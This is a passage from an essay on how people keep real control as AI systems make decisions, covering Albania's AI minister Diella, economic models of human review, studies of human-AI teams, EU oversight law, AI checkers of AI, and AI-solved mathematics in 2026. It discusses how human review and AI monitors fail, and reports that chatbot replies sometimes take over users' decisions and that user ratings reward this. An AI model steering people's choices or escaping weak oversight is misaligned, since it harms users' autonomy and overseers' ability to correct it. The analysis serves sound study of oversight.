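The reply does not settle whom such a system should work for. If there is no optimal balance between immediate relief and long-term recovery, an AI system that chooses a balance has made a political decision, however well it reasons. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a companion piece to the essay, Farrell distinguishes between people who want officials to carry out the leader's orders and those who want them to respond better to the public. Some of the same tools could serve either group. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicted in 2025 that managers would be able to give an order and up to millions of AI agents would obey in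 unison. Human officials who delay or object can obstruct good policies, but they are also one of the ways people below the top influence what a government does.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement and make government tenders "100% free of corruption". TechBriefly's *Albania appoints Diella AI minister for public procurement* (2025) explains that the appointment was symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18. According to the Tirana Times, the presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so formal authority stayed with a human politician.

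*Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Diella began as a chatbot, which Albania's information society agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The procurement system was still only a plan in 2026. In a press conference that the Albanian Government published that year, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of specifications, the World Bank had raised no objection, and the government was ready to start building. Diella would gather companies' documents from more than 40 public registries, draft technical specifications, calculate spending limits and evaluate bids. Anyone with a complaint could have the whole process reviewed manually.

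It isn't clear how much Diella would decide. Rama said it would do all this work through "intelligent algorithms", but the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports him as saying that AI would support every step and people would still make the decisions.

An honest evaluator would be better than a bribed one, but the result also depends on how the tender weighs price against quality. Suppose one builder scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and another scores 75 and 90. If price counts for 70% of the total, the first builder wins by 81 points to 79.5. If it counts for 60%, the second wins by 81 to 78. A dishonest official who could no longer alter the scores might still get the result he wanted by choosing the weights, or by writing a specification that only one company could meet.

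The people who build the system matter too. A year after Diella's appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging.

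## Human review: when approval becomes a formality

Promising manual review, as Albania did, is a common response to worries about AI decisions. Many governments and companies go further and say that a person will look at each decision and can reject it. How much control this gives people depends on how much the reviewer knows about the case and how much time they have to learn more.

### A boss who knows less than her subordinate

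The distinction between formal and real authority comes from the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997). *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* models a boss who can always overrule a subordinate but often knows less than the subordinate does. The model was meant for companies and government departments, but it also suits a human reviewer and an AI system.

Suppose a county engineer chooses one road scheme each week from a list, and an AI system proposes one. The schemes all look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be a disaster, so a blind choice is worse than building nothing. The engineer has probability *E* of finding out which scheme is best, and the AI has probability *e*.

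If the engineer knows the best scheme, she chooses it, and the county gets a benefit of 1. If only the AI has worked out the options, she accepts its proposal because she has nothing better. That proposal is worth α on average, where α is between 0 and 1, because the AI may select for something slightly different from what the county wants. For example, it might rank schemes by how many potholes they fill rather than how much time they save people. If neither has worked out the options, the county builds nothing and gets 0.

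Leaving out the cost of investigating, the county's average payoff is

*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

The first term covers the weeks when the engineer decides, and the second covers the weeks when the AI does. With α at 0.9, a modest AI and a much stronger one compare as follows.

| | Modest AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer knows the best scheme (*E*) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| AI knows the options (*e*) | 0.60 | 0.98 |
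| Engineer decides | 50% of weeks | 2% |
| AI decides | 30% | 96% |
| Nobody decides | 20% | 2% |
| County's payoff | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The county is about 15% better off with the stronger AI. The engineer has the same legal power in both columns and signs every scheme. But in the second column, the county would get almost the same roads if she signed the schemes without reading them.

In the model, the engineer investigates until the effort of learning a little more outweighs the benefit, which is proportional to 1 − α*e*. This factor is 0.46 with the modest AI and 0.12 with the stronger one, so the benefit of investigating falls by about three-quarters. Investigating less need not mean she has become lazy, since a conscientious engineer would also spend those hours on something more useful.

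Aghion and Tirole show that bosses also approve more proposals unexamined when they supervise more people or when a decision is urgent. Someone who reviews 12 cases in an eight-hour day has 40 minutes for each. If an AI system raises the number to 400, she has 72 seconds. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how many AI agents one expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue, and they expect the number to depend on the task.

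Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI poorly in one respect. They think bosses have a good reason to interfere less than they could, since subordinates who expect to be overruled stop looking for good ideas. They even find that a company gains by giving its managers slightly too much to supervise. An AI system presumably wouldn't be discouraged, so people could check its work as often as they liked and lose only their own time.

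### When the AI's aims are off

All of this assumed an α of 0.9. If α is 0.5, the stronger AI gives the county a payoff of 0.50, while the weaker AI and a busy engineer give 0.65. The two arrangements are equally good when α is about 0.73, and below that the county would do better with the weaker AI, which requires the engineer to think.

A county that knows α is low can investigate more schemes itself or buy a different system. If the proposals are harmful, which the basic model rules out, the engineer can refuse them all. A veto can also get information out of a better-informed subordinate. In a variation that Aghion and Tirole describe, one option would cause a loss, and the subordinate can prove to his boss which one it is. She can refuse to approve anything until he does. Drug regulators do something like this when they demand trial data from a company that knows far more chemistry than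 they do. So formal authority has some value even to a person who could never have found the best option herself.

It is much less useful if nobody knows α. The engineer can compare the AI's favourite scheme with the best one only in weeks when she and the AI have both worked out the answer. That happens in 30% of weeks with the modest AI and 2% with the stronger one, so 1,000 decisions would give her 300 comparisons in the first case and 20 in the second.

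Suppose α is the share of cases in which the AI's top-ranked scheme is also the county's. A system with an α of 0.9 would agree with her in about 18 of the 20 comparisons. One with an α of 0.7, which is bad enough to make the county regret buying it, would still have about a 1 in 28 chance of agreeing with her at least that often. With 300 comparisons, she would almost never confuse the two. Checking fewer cases therefore leaves people with less evidence about whether it is safe to check so few.

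The 20 comparisons may also be unrepresentative, because the cases a person can still work out are probably the easy ones. An AI system could serve the county well in those cases and badly in the rest.

### What happens when people check AI advice

In the model, the engineer always knows whether she has found the best scheme, but real reviewers often think they know better than an AI when they don't.

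Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are fairly direct evidence about human review.

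Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54.

In two experiments with the same design, people who saw an AI's answer before deciding did worse than the AI alone in one and better in the other. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it every time. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but people who saw the AI's answer were right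 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

A simple example shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The AI makes 10 errors, and the reviewer spots 8 of them. But she also disagrees with the AI in 198 cases where it is right, so she is right in only 8 of their 206 disagreements, or about 4%. If she always follows her own judgement, the number of errors rises from 10 to 200, and if she always defers to the AI, her review changes nothing. To be useful, she has to tell the 8 from the 198, and the experiments suggest that people in her position usually can't.

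People may do better than these experiments suggest, because most of the experiments gave them little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on which answers were correct.

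Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations of the AI's reasoning made no significant difference. Berger and colleagues think this average combines two opposite effects. When people got explanations without feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes no benefit. This makes sense, since an explanation can only help a person who can find out whether similar explanations tend to be right. But no experiment in the collection deliberately varied the feedback, and the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways.

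Combining separate judgements may work better than having one party review the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone, because their different mistakes partly cancelled out. This gives people a useful role as long as they are right about enough of the cases that the AI gets wrong.

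The meta-analysis covers studies only up to mid-2023, and Berger and colleagues reanalysed the old experiments instead of running new ones, so neither includes people reviewing the AI systems of 2026. Those systems can answer a reviewer's questions, which may help her. But they are also better than people at many more tasks, and human review did worst when the AI was better than the person at the task.

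### Laws that require a human

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two problems. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect, which is to notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it. Second, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the caseworker who approved the decision, although officials and suppliers further up chose the system.

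The second problem is more serious for control because it undermines what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing. A caseworker with 72 seconds per file may well be accountable for the system's effects, but she has no real chance to understand them, and the people who could have understood the system are no longer accountable for it.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This is a demanding standard, and one could object that even a poor reviewer will stop a few absurd decisions and give citizens somebody to complain to. Those are real benefits, but an agency can provide them without describing the reviewer as a safeguard against errors she has no way of seeing.

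The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known rule of this type. Under *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to properly understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that they must be able to stop or override the system.

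These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

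The delay is partly due to late technical standards, which matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to say when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and that testing for either will be complicated.

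The experiments support Article 14's design requirements more than its expectations of people. Knowing that she tends to trust machines too much doesn't tell a reviewer in which of the 206 disagreements she should overrule the AI. It could even make her decisions worse if she responded by overruling it more often. Feedback looks more promising, so a standard could require companies to tell overseers how their past decisions turned out. It could also require a measured result, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that overseers catch. Airports already test their staff this way by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

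For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, *Article 14* goes further and forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would catch 30% of false matches and they worked independently, together they would catch 51%. But each may check less carefully because the other is checking too. Aghion and Tirole found that several bosses who share the benefit of a good decision often investigate less in total than one boss would. Requiring separate confirmation should help, though both people still start from the machine's suggested match. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

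### People who hand over their own decisions

The law doesn't assign a reviewer to a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, but she has full formal authority over the decision and can ignore the reply. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often people in her position let the AI decide.

Four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone less able to run their own life. It could give them false beliefs, replace their judgements about right and wrong with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values because the AI had made the decision or written the words. One Claude model discarded conversations where these risks hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger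 one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Milder handovers were much more common, and the moderate rate for actions was about 1 in 113. In those moderate cases, people regularly asked the AI what to do and delegated some significant decisions to it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

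These figures describe conversations that could do harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Many in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The phrase "it wasn't me" came up. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

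The measurements are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the ratings they checked were within one step of a human's rating, but the scale has only four steps, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. They also saw only single conversations, so they could not tell a person who asks for help with one difficult letter from a person who asks about everything.

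Deferring to an AI is also not necessarily a loss. Sharma and colleagues agree, and they don't count someone who has GPS as disempowered for forgetting how to navigate by the stars. A shy man who gets help writing a letter that says what he means has gained some agency. The 1 in 113 figure is not a count of people who have lost control of their lives.

Users' ratings are more worrying than the rates. In a separate sample of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

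A company that trained its AI on such ratings could therefore reward it for taking decisions away from people. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, on 360 invented conversations. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often replies were disempowering, so the scoring did little to prevent them.

They also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The cause is unclear. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with an AI, or the users who leave ratings may have changed.

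### Reviewing aims, samples and results

Defenders of delegation have a good reply to most of these concerns. They can argue that checking every decision is a poor use of people's time, just as it would be for a company director to approve every invoice. On this view, people can keep control by setting the AI's goals, closely examining a sample of its work and measuring the results.

The county's formula supports them. With the stronger AI, if the engineer successfully investigated five times as many schemes, raising *E* from 0.02 to 0.10, the payoff would increase by only about 0.01. If she instead spent her time improving the AI's instructions and raised α from 0.9 to 0.98, the payoff would increase by almost 0.08. When an AI decides nearly everything, its goals matter much more than whether a person catches one more of its mistakes.

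Sampling also makes better use of time. If an agency makes a million benefit decisions a year, checking each one for a minute takes almost 17,000 hours, and few people could find a subtle error in a minute. Investigating 1,000 randomly chosen decisions for three hours each takes 3,000 hours. If the agency finds 30 wrong decisions, it can be fairly confident that the true error rate is between 2% and 4%. It can also see whether the errors fall mostly on one group.

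Some faults are visible only in the overall pattern. The British liver scheme's neglect of younger patients would have been hard to find by checking offers one by one, because each liver went to somebody who badly needed it. The neglect showed up when people compared results across age groups.

But a sample protects the system more than the individual. At a 3% error rate, 30,000 people a year get a wrong decision, and the investigation finds 30 of them. The rest need a way to appeal to someone with the time to look properly and the power to change the result. An appeal still reviews a single decision, but it is more promising because the claimant brings information the AI may not have had.

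People can measure the results of an AI's decisions without understanding how it reached them, just as a clinical trial can test a drug that nobody understands. This is harder when the decision itself prevents anyone from seeing whether it was right. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank could estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid by lending to a small random share of them, though this would cost some money.

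People also have to be able to act on what they find. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which a subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss can reverse the decision later at a cost. The boss will then tolerate any mistake that costs less than reversing it. If it costs £10,000 to rehouse a family that the AI has placed in the wrong flat, the council will tend to leave families in flats that are £9,000 worse for them. Suddenly reversing the aerosol programme could do more harm than almost anything a review would reveal. Reviewing decisions afterwards is a good substitute for approving them in advance only where people can reverse them without great expense or harm.

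### Using AI to check AI

A second AI system can help human reviewers by screening proposals first. Suppose an AI system makes 100 proposals, of which 10 are bad. If the checker flags 80% of the bad proposals and 5% of the good ones, it will flag about 12 or 13, of which 8 are bad. The human reviewer can then ignore the rest and spend eight times as long on each flagged proposal. Only two bad proposals will get through without a person seeing them.

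Some evidence suggests that people can judge arguments about questions they couldn't have answered alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable, since each question had a known answer and the judges could see which quotations really came from the story. In a dispute about housing policy, the best argument may rest on a forecast, which nobody can check against a source.

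Checkers are most useful when they make different mistakes from the system they check. Two models from one company, trained on much the same data, may make many of the same mistakes. If the checker in the example misses half of the bad proposals because it shares the first system's blind spot, and catches 80% of the rest, six bad proposals get through instead of two. The reviewer would see fewer flags and might conclude that the first system had improved. An agency could reduce this risk by buying its checker from a competitor, although competitors also train their models on many of the same sources.

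The reviewer also loses some of her real authority to the checker, since she now sees only what it flags. To keep control of the process, she would also have to test the checker by planting errors and sometimes investigating a case it has passed. This is manageable and requires much less expertise than doing the original work. But someone has to be able to confirm that a planted error is really an error, and for the hardest problems there may eventually be no person who can.

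Where the method works, a few auditors could control a system that makes millions of decisions better than thousands of caseworkers with a minute for each file. The auditors would have important work, but the caseworkers would no longer take part in the decisions. Whether the caseworkers still had any say would depend on who chose the aims the auditors enforced.

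## Mathematics in 2026: people in a field where AI solves the leading problems

In 2026 AI solved many of the leading problems in mathematics and in theoretical computer science, the study of what computers can do efficiently. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, an ordinary computer can verify every step, so mathematicians can trust it without understanding the idea behind it or relying on another AI system. These fields therefore show what happens to people when AI takes over the hardest part of their work but they can still tell whether its answers are right.

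### How many problems AI has solved

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Mentions measure how much attention a problem has had, which isn't the same as how deep it is. But the ranking does rule out the suspicion that AI has only picked off obscure problems nobody had seriously tried.

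The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) thought this could be more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made no progress on more than 90% of them. Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate is that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

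Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also make up about a fifth of OpenAI's 372. These results would be less impressive if most of them were counterexamples, because a computer can sometimes find one by trying enough cases. For example, Euler conjectured in 1769 that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power, and a computer search disproved this in 1966 by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

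### The cheapest network

One result from November shows in some detail how people and AI divided the work. Suppose an engineer has to connect four villages by cable. The possible links are A–B for £1 million, B–C for £2 million, A–C for £3 million, C–D for £4 million and B–D for £5 million. She can consider them from cheapest to most expensive, laying each one unless its two ends are already connected through other villages. She lays A–B and B–C, skips A–C, lays C–D and skips B–D. This costs £7 million and is the cheapest way to connect all four villages. Computer scientists call such a network a minimum spanning tree.

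Other people can check her answer without repeating her work. Each link she skipped would have closed a loop, and they check that it is the most expensive link in that loop. A–C would have closed a loop with links costing £1 million and £2 million, and B–D would have closed one with links costing £2 million and £4 million. Both skipped links are the most expensive in their loops, so she hasn't missed a saving.

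The time needed to sort a network's links by cost grows faster than the number of links. Computer scientists wanted a linear-time method, which would take only twice as long on a network with twice as many links. They found one in the 1990s, but it relies on random choices. Without random choices, the best known running time was longer by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function. It grows so slowly that it is at most about 4 for any network that could physically exist, but for decades nobody could remove it.

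Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a passage that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. People who solve a famous problem have a reason to exaggerate their own part, so their account is fairly strong evidence that the ideas came from the AI.

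The result may not change how anyone lays cable. In 2002 two researchers published an algorithm that is essentially as fast as any non-random method based on comparing costs can be, although nobody could work out how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, the 2002 algorithm must already run in linear time. In November people mainly learned that linear time is possible. Other researchers used that knowledge quickly. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper about finding the shortest routes through a network, cited the result before the month was over and came with its own Lean files and acknowledgement of AI help.

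### The work left to people

Khanna and colleagues checked, simplified and explained the AI's result. People also had to decide that the problem was worth giving to the AI, and they will have to teach the result to students. It isn't clear how long people will keep any of these jobs.

Choosing questions looks the safest. Nicholas Williams, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), points out that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. A person who picks the question and asks an AI system for the proof is exercising what Bandura calls proxy agency, much as a client does with a lawyer. But AI already has some influence here. Leech and colleagues used a list of the top 500 open problems, ranked by AI systems, to show how important OpenAI's results were. If mathematicians came to rely on such lists, they would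 do less of the choosing themselves, even though they would still have the right to choose their questions.

Human checking of proofs has shrunk the most. Aaronson notes that Lean certifies a proof more thoroughly than a journal normally would, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI's ability to translate ordinary proofs into checkable ones is changing mathematics. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians wanted it to mean. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that however large a number you pick, there are two primes beyond it that differ by 2. If the translation left out "beyond it", Lean would accept a proof that used only the numbers 3 and 5. Reading a one-line statement takes far less work than reading a 200-page proof, but the reader has to know what the statement should mean.

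Only 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate, so much of it still needed checking. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

Some of the proofs are hard to explain because they are close to unreadable. One of them settled the unique games conjecture. If P and NP differ, as nearly all experts assume, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that her husband Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she wrote that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask Astra to state the central claims, which it put together from pieces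 scattered across the text. People may therefore need AI to explain AI proofs as well as to produce them.

Nobody else can understand the proof for her, still, just as nobody can get fit on another person's behalf. Aaronson also sees a practical reason to keep people at the centre. If the right mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions, he thinks, they could do all sorts of new things with them. He admits that this argument fails for anyone who is happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

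### What mathematicians say about it

Moshkovitz has lost more than most people in the field. She had also spent about two years on the minimum spanning tree problem, and AI settled both it and the unique games conjecture within seven weeks. She still described one possible future as "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas that AI could help check and implement". Roman Sauer, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, recognised one of his favourite tricks, from a paper with Sabine Braun, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned, and concluded that mathematicians should greatly widen their idea of what they do instead of retreating to whatever still seems human.

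Others mainly feel loss. Williams thinks human understanding must always be the goal, but he is sad for people who like solving problems. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Kirwin Hampshire (2026), who hopes to enter the field, dismisses the idea that people can make a living by appraising and presenting AI proofs. Universities also pay mathematicians to teach and review papers, but in his view they expect theorems in return. He writes that a few older researchers may keep their posts, and that he might find time for mathematics in the evenings.

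Hampshire's worry about pay leads to one about training. It takes years to become good enough to contribute to mathematics, and Henry Bradford, also in the Proofs and Prompts collection, fears that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend them. A modest open problem used to be a good thesis topic. If AI can solve it for a few hundred dollars, a supervisor can still assign it as an exercise, but an employer can no longer learn much about the student from the solution. Without new experts, there would eventually be nobody to choose questions or notice that a formal statement is wrong. That could take decades, whereas Polish endoscopists may have lost some of their skill in three months.

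The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) likewise reports that experts expect graduate students to suffer most. Clément Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, thinks senior researchers have a duty to look after them. He wants his colleagues to work out first why society pays them, which might be to discover things, spread knowledge, train students or solve practical problems. The answer matters because a department can survive AI that proves theorems if it exists to train people, but probably not if it exists to produce theorems.

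Isabelle Gallagher (2026), head of the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping in *Slow Maths*. But she thinks the trouble started before AI, when mathematicians began racing to publish and giving ever larger prizes to a few people for their productivity. The new tools would presumably be less of a threat in a profession that rewarded understanding more than output.

Some of the anger is about control. Henry Wilton wrote that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that OpenAI had used them up without naming authors, submitting to journals or explaining how it chose the problems. The Association for Human Mathematics, a new group, objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson finds that position untenable because anyone may attempt a mathematical problem and a ban would be impossible to enforce. He seems right, but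 that doesn't answer Wilton's complaint about how OpenAI published the results. The company could have given mathematicians more time and information, and it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. It did publish on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, so a few people in the field had a say.

These reactions come from people who chose to write, many of them within days of the October release. They show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

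### Klein's button

In October 2026 the columnist Ezra Klein, whose father is a mathematician, drew a general lesson from these events in a New York Times column called "Would You Press This Button?". *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) summarises the column and replies to it. In Klein's parable, pressing the button would bring new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. In exchange, China would move so far ahead that you would barely understand the world you lived in, and you could never take back control. China stands for AI in the parable.

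Klein leans towards not pressing it. He has never understood his father's work or how an MRI scanner works, but some person always did, and in his view that kept it a human story. He thinks human control is inseparable from human comprehension. Drawing on Francis Fukuyama, he also argues that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity.

Fondacaro, who has worked in law and psychology, replies that this is how things look to people at the top of their field. Most people already depend on experts they can't follow and on decisions by people they will never meet. People control MRI scanners through regulation, licensing and liability, and hardly anyone needs to know the physics. In his view, people get a sense of autonomy from having a real say at work, in health care and in public institutions. AI threatens the few whose identity depends on being at the frontier, and its effect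 on everyone else depends on whether they get that say.

Fondacaro is right that people can control something most of them don't understand. But the institutions that regulate scanners employ physicists who do understand them, and Klein is asking about a world in which even the physicists can't. An institution's ability to cope with that would depend on having an independent way to check the AI's results. Lean can confirm a proof that no mathematician has understood, and a trial can show that a drug works even when no chemist knows why. Klein's claim that control and comprehension are inseparable is therefore too strong. Fondacaro's reply is least convincing for decisions that can't be checked this way, because citizens with a say in them would have little basis for judging.

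Fondacaro may also underestimate how many people have something to lose. A village electrician has never worked at the frontier of science, but she is the person her neighbours call when the lights go out. If AI took over that job, she would lose something quite similar to what Klein's father has lost.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess players have lived with stronger machines since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the game has not suffered. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, although many of those accounts are inactive and the pandemic brought in a lot of new players.

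Professional Go players faced a similar change in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee retired three years later, partly because no human could be the best player any more. Other professionals kept playing. Fondacaro cites a study by Shin and colleagues (2023), who used a strong Go program to compare more than 5.8 million professional moves, made over 71 years, with the alternatives. They found that the quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman AI arrived. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better decisions.

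This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine that beats them. But a program graded the moves, so players could raise their scores partly by memorising what such programs recommend. The improvement may be smaller in positions they have never studied.

Mathematicians can probably learn from AI in the same way, but that doesn't give them the same future as Go players. As djbinder points out, Go is a contest between people, so professionals can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become. They can play a new game tomorrow, and thousands of fans will watch. Mathematics is cumulative, so once the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it. People can still enjoy finding their own proof of a known result, but that is closer to Hampshire's mathematics in the evenings than to a career.

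### Why medicine and government are different

In mathematics, people can delegate the search for an answer to AI and still check the result almost perfectly. P versus NP, now perhaps the most famous open problem, is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every possible group. But if an AI system proposed 300 names, anyone with access to the data could check the answer by looking up all 44,850 pairs.

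If the AI system reported instead that no such group exists, there would be no list of names to check. Politicians often have to judge claims of this kind, for example that no other budget would have done more for the poor. Most political claims have no formal proof that a computer could verify.

Mistakes in mathematics are also cheap. The three proofs that OpenAI withdrew may have cost some readers an evening, while three drugs withdrawn after people had started taking them could have cost lives. Nor does it usually matter who gets there first. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ, and a researcher who needs the theorem can use either. If the two companies each wrote a formula for allocating livers, the formulas could choose different patients, and no proof checker could say which patient should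 live. (There are exceptions within mathematics. Someone who secretly found a fast way to break common encryption could read other people's messages.)

For people's work, the comparison may mislead in the opposite direction. AI probably improved so quickly at mathematics partly because a computer can mark its practice answers and because a proof, unlike medical research, needs no laboratory or volunteers. In *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026), Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, says that their intuition for setting up a new experiment feels like witchcraft to him. A model that can prove almost anything would still need a person or a robot to run that experiment.

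## Life without needed work: evidence on leisure and social life

If robots ran the experiments too, biologists would be in the same position as mathematicians, and in time so might everyone else. Many people fear that once AI does every task that somebody needs done, they will have only leisure and social life, meaning that they will act only for enjoyment or company and nothing important will go worse if they stop.

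This fear combines three questions: what people would do all day, whether it would be good for them, and whether it would count as agency. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, someone who fishes every day for forty years might live very well but have no effect on anything beyond their fishing.

### Would any necessary work remain?

The claim assumes AI would leave people no necessary work. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives three reasons to expect some paid tasks to remain even if AI is more productive than people at every useful task.

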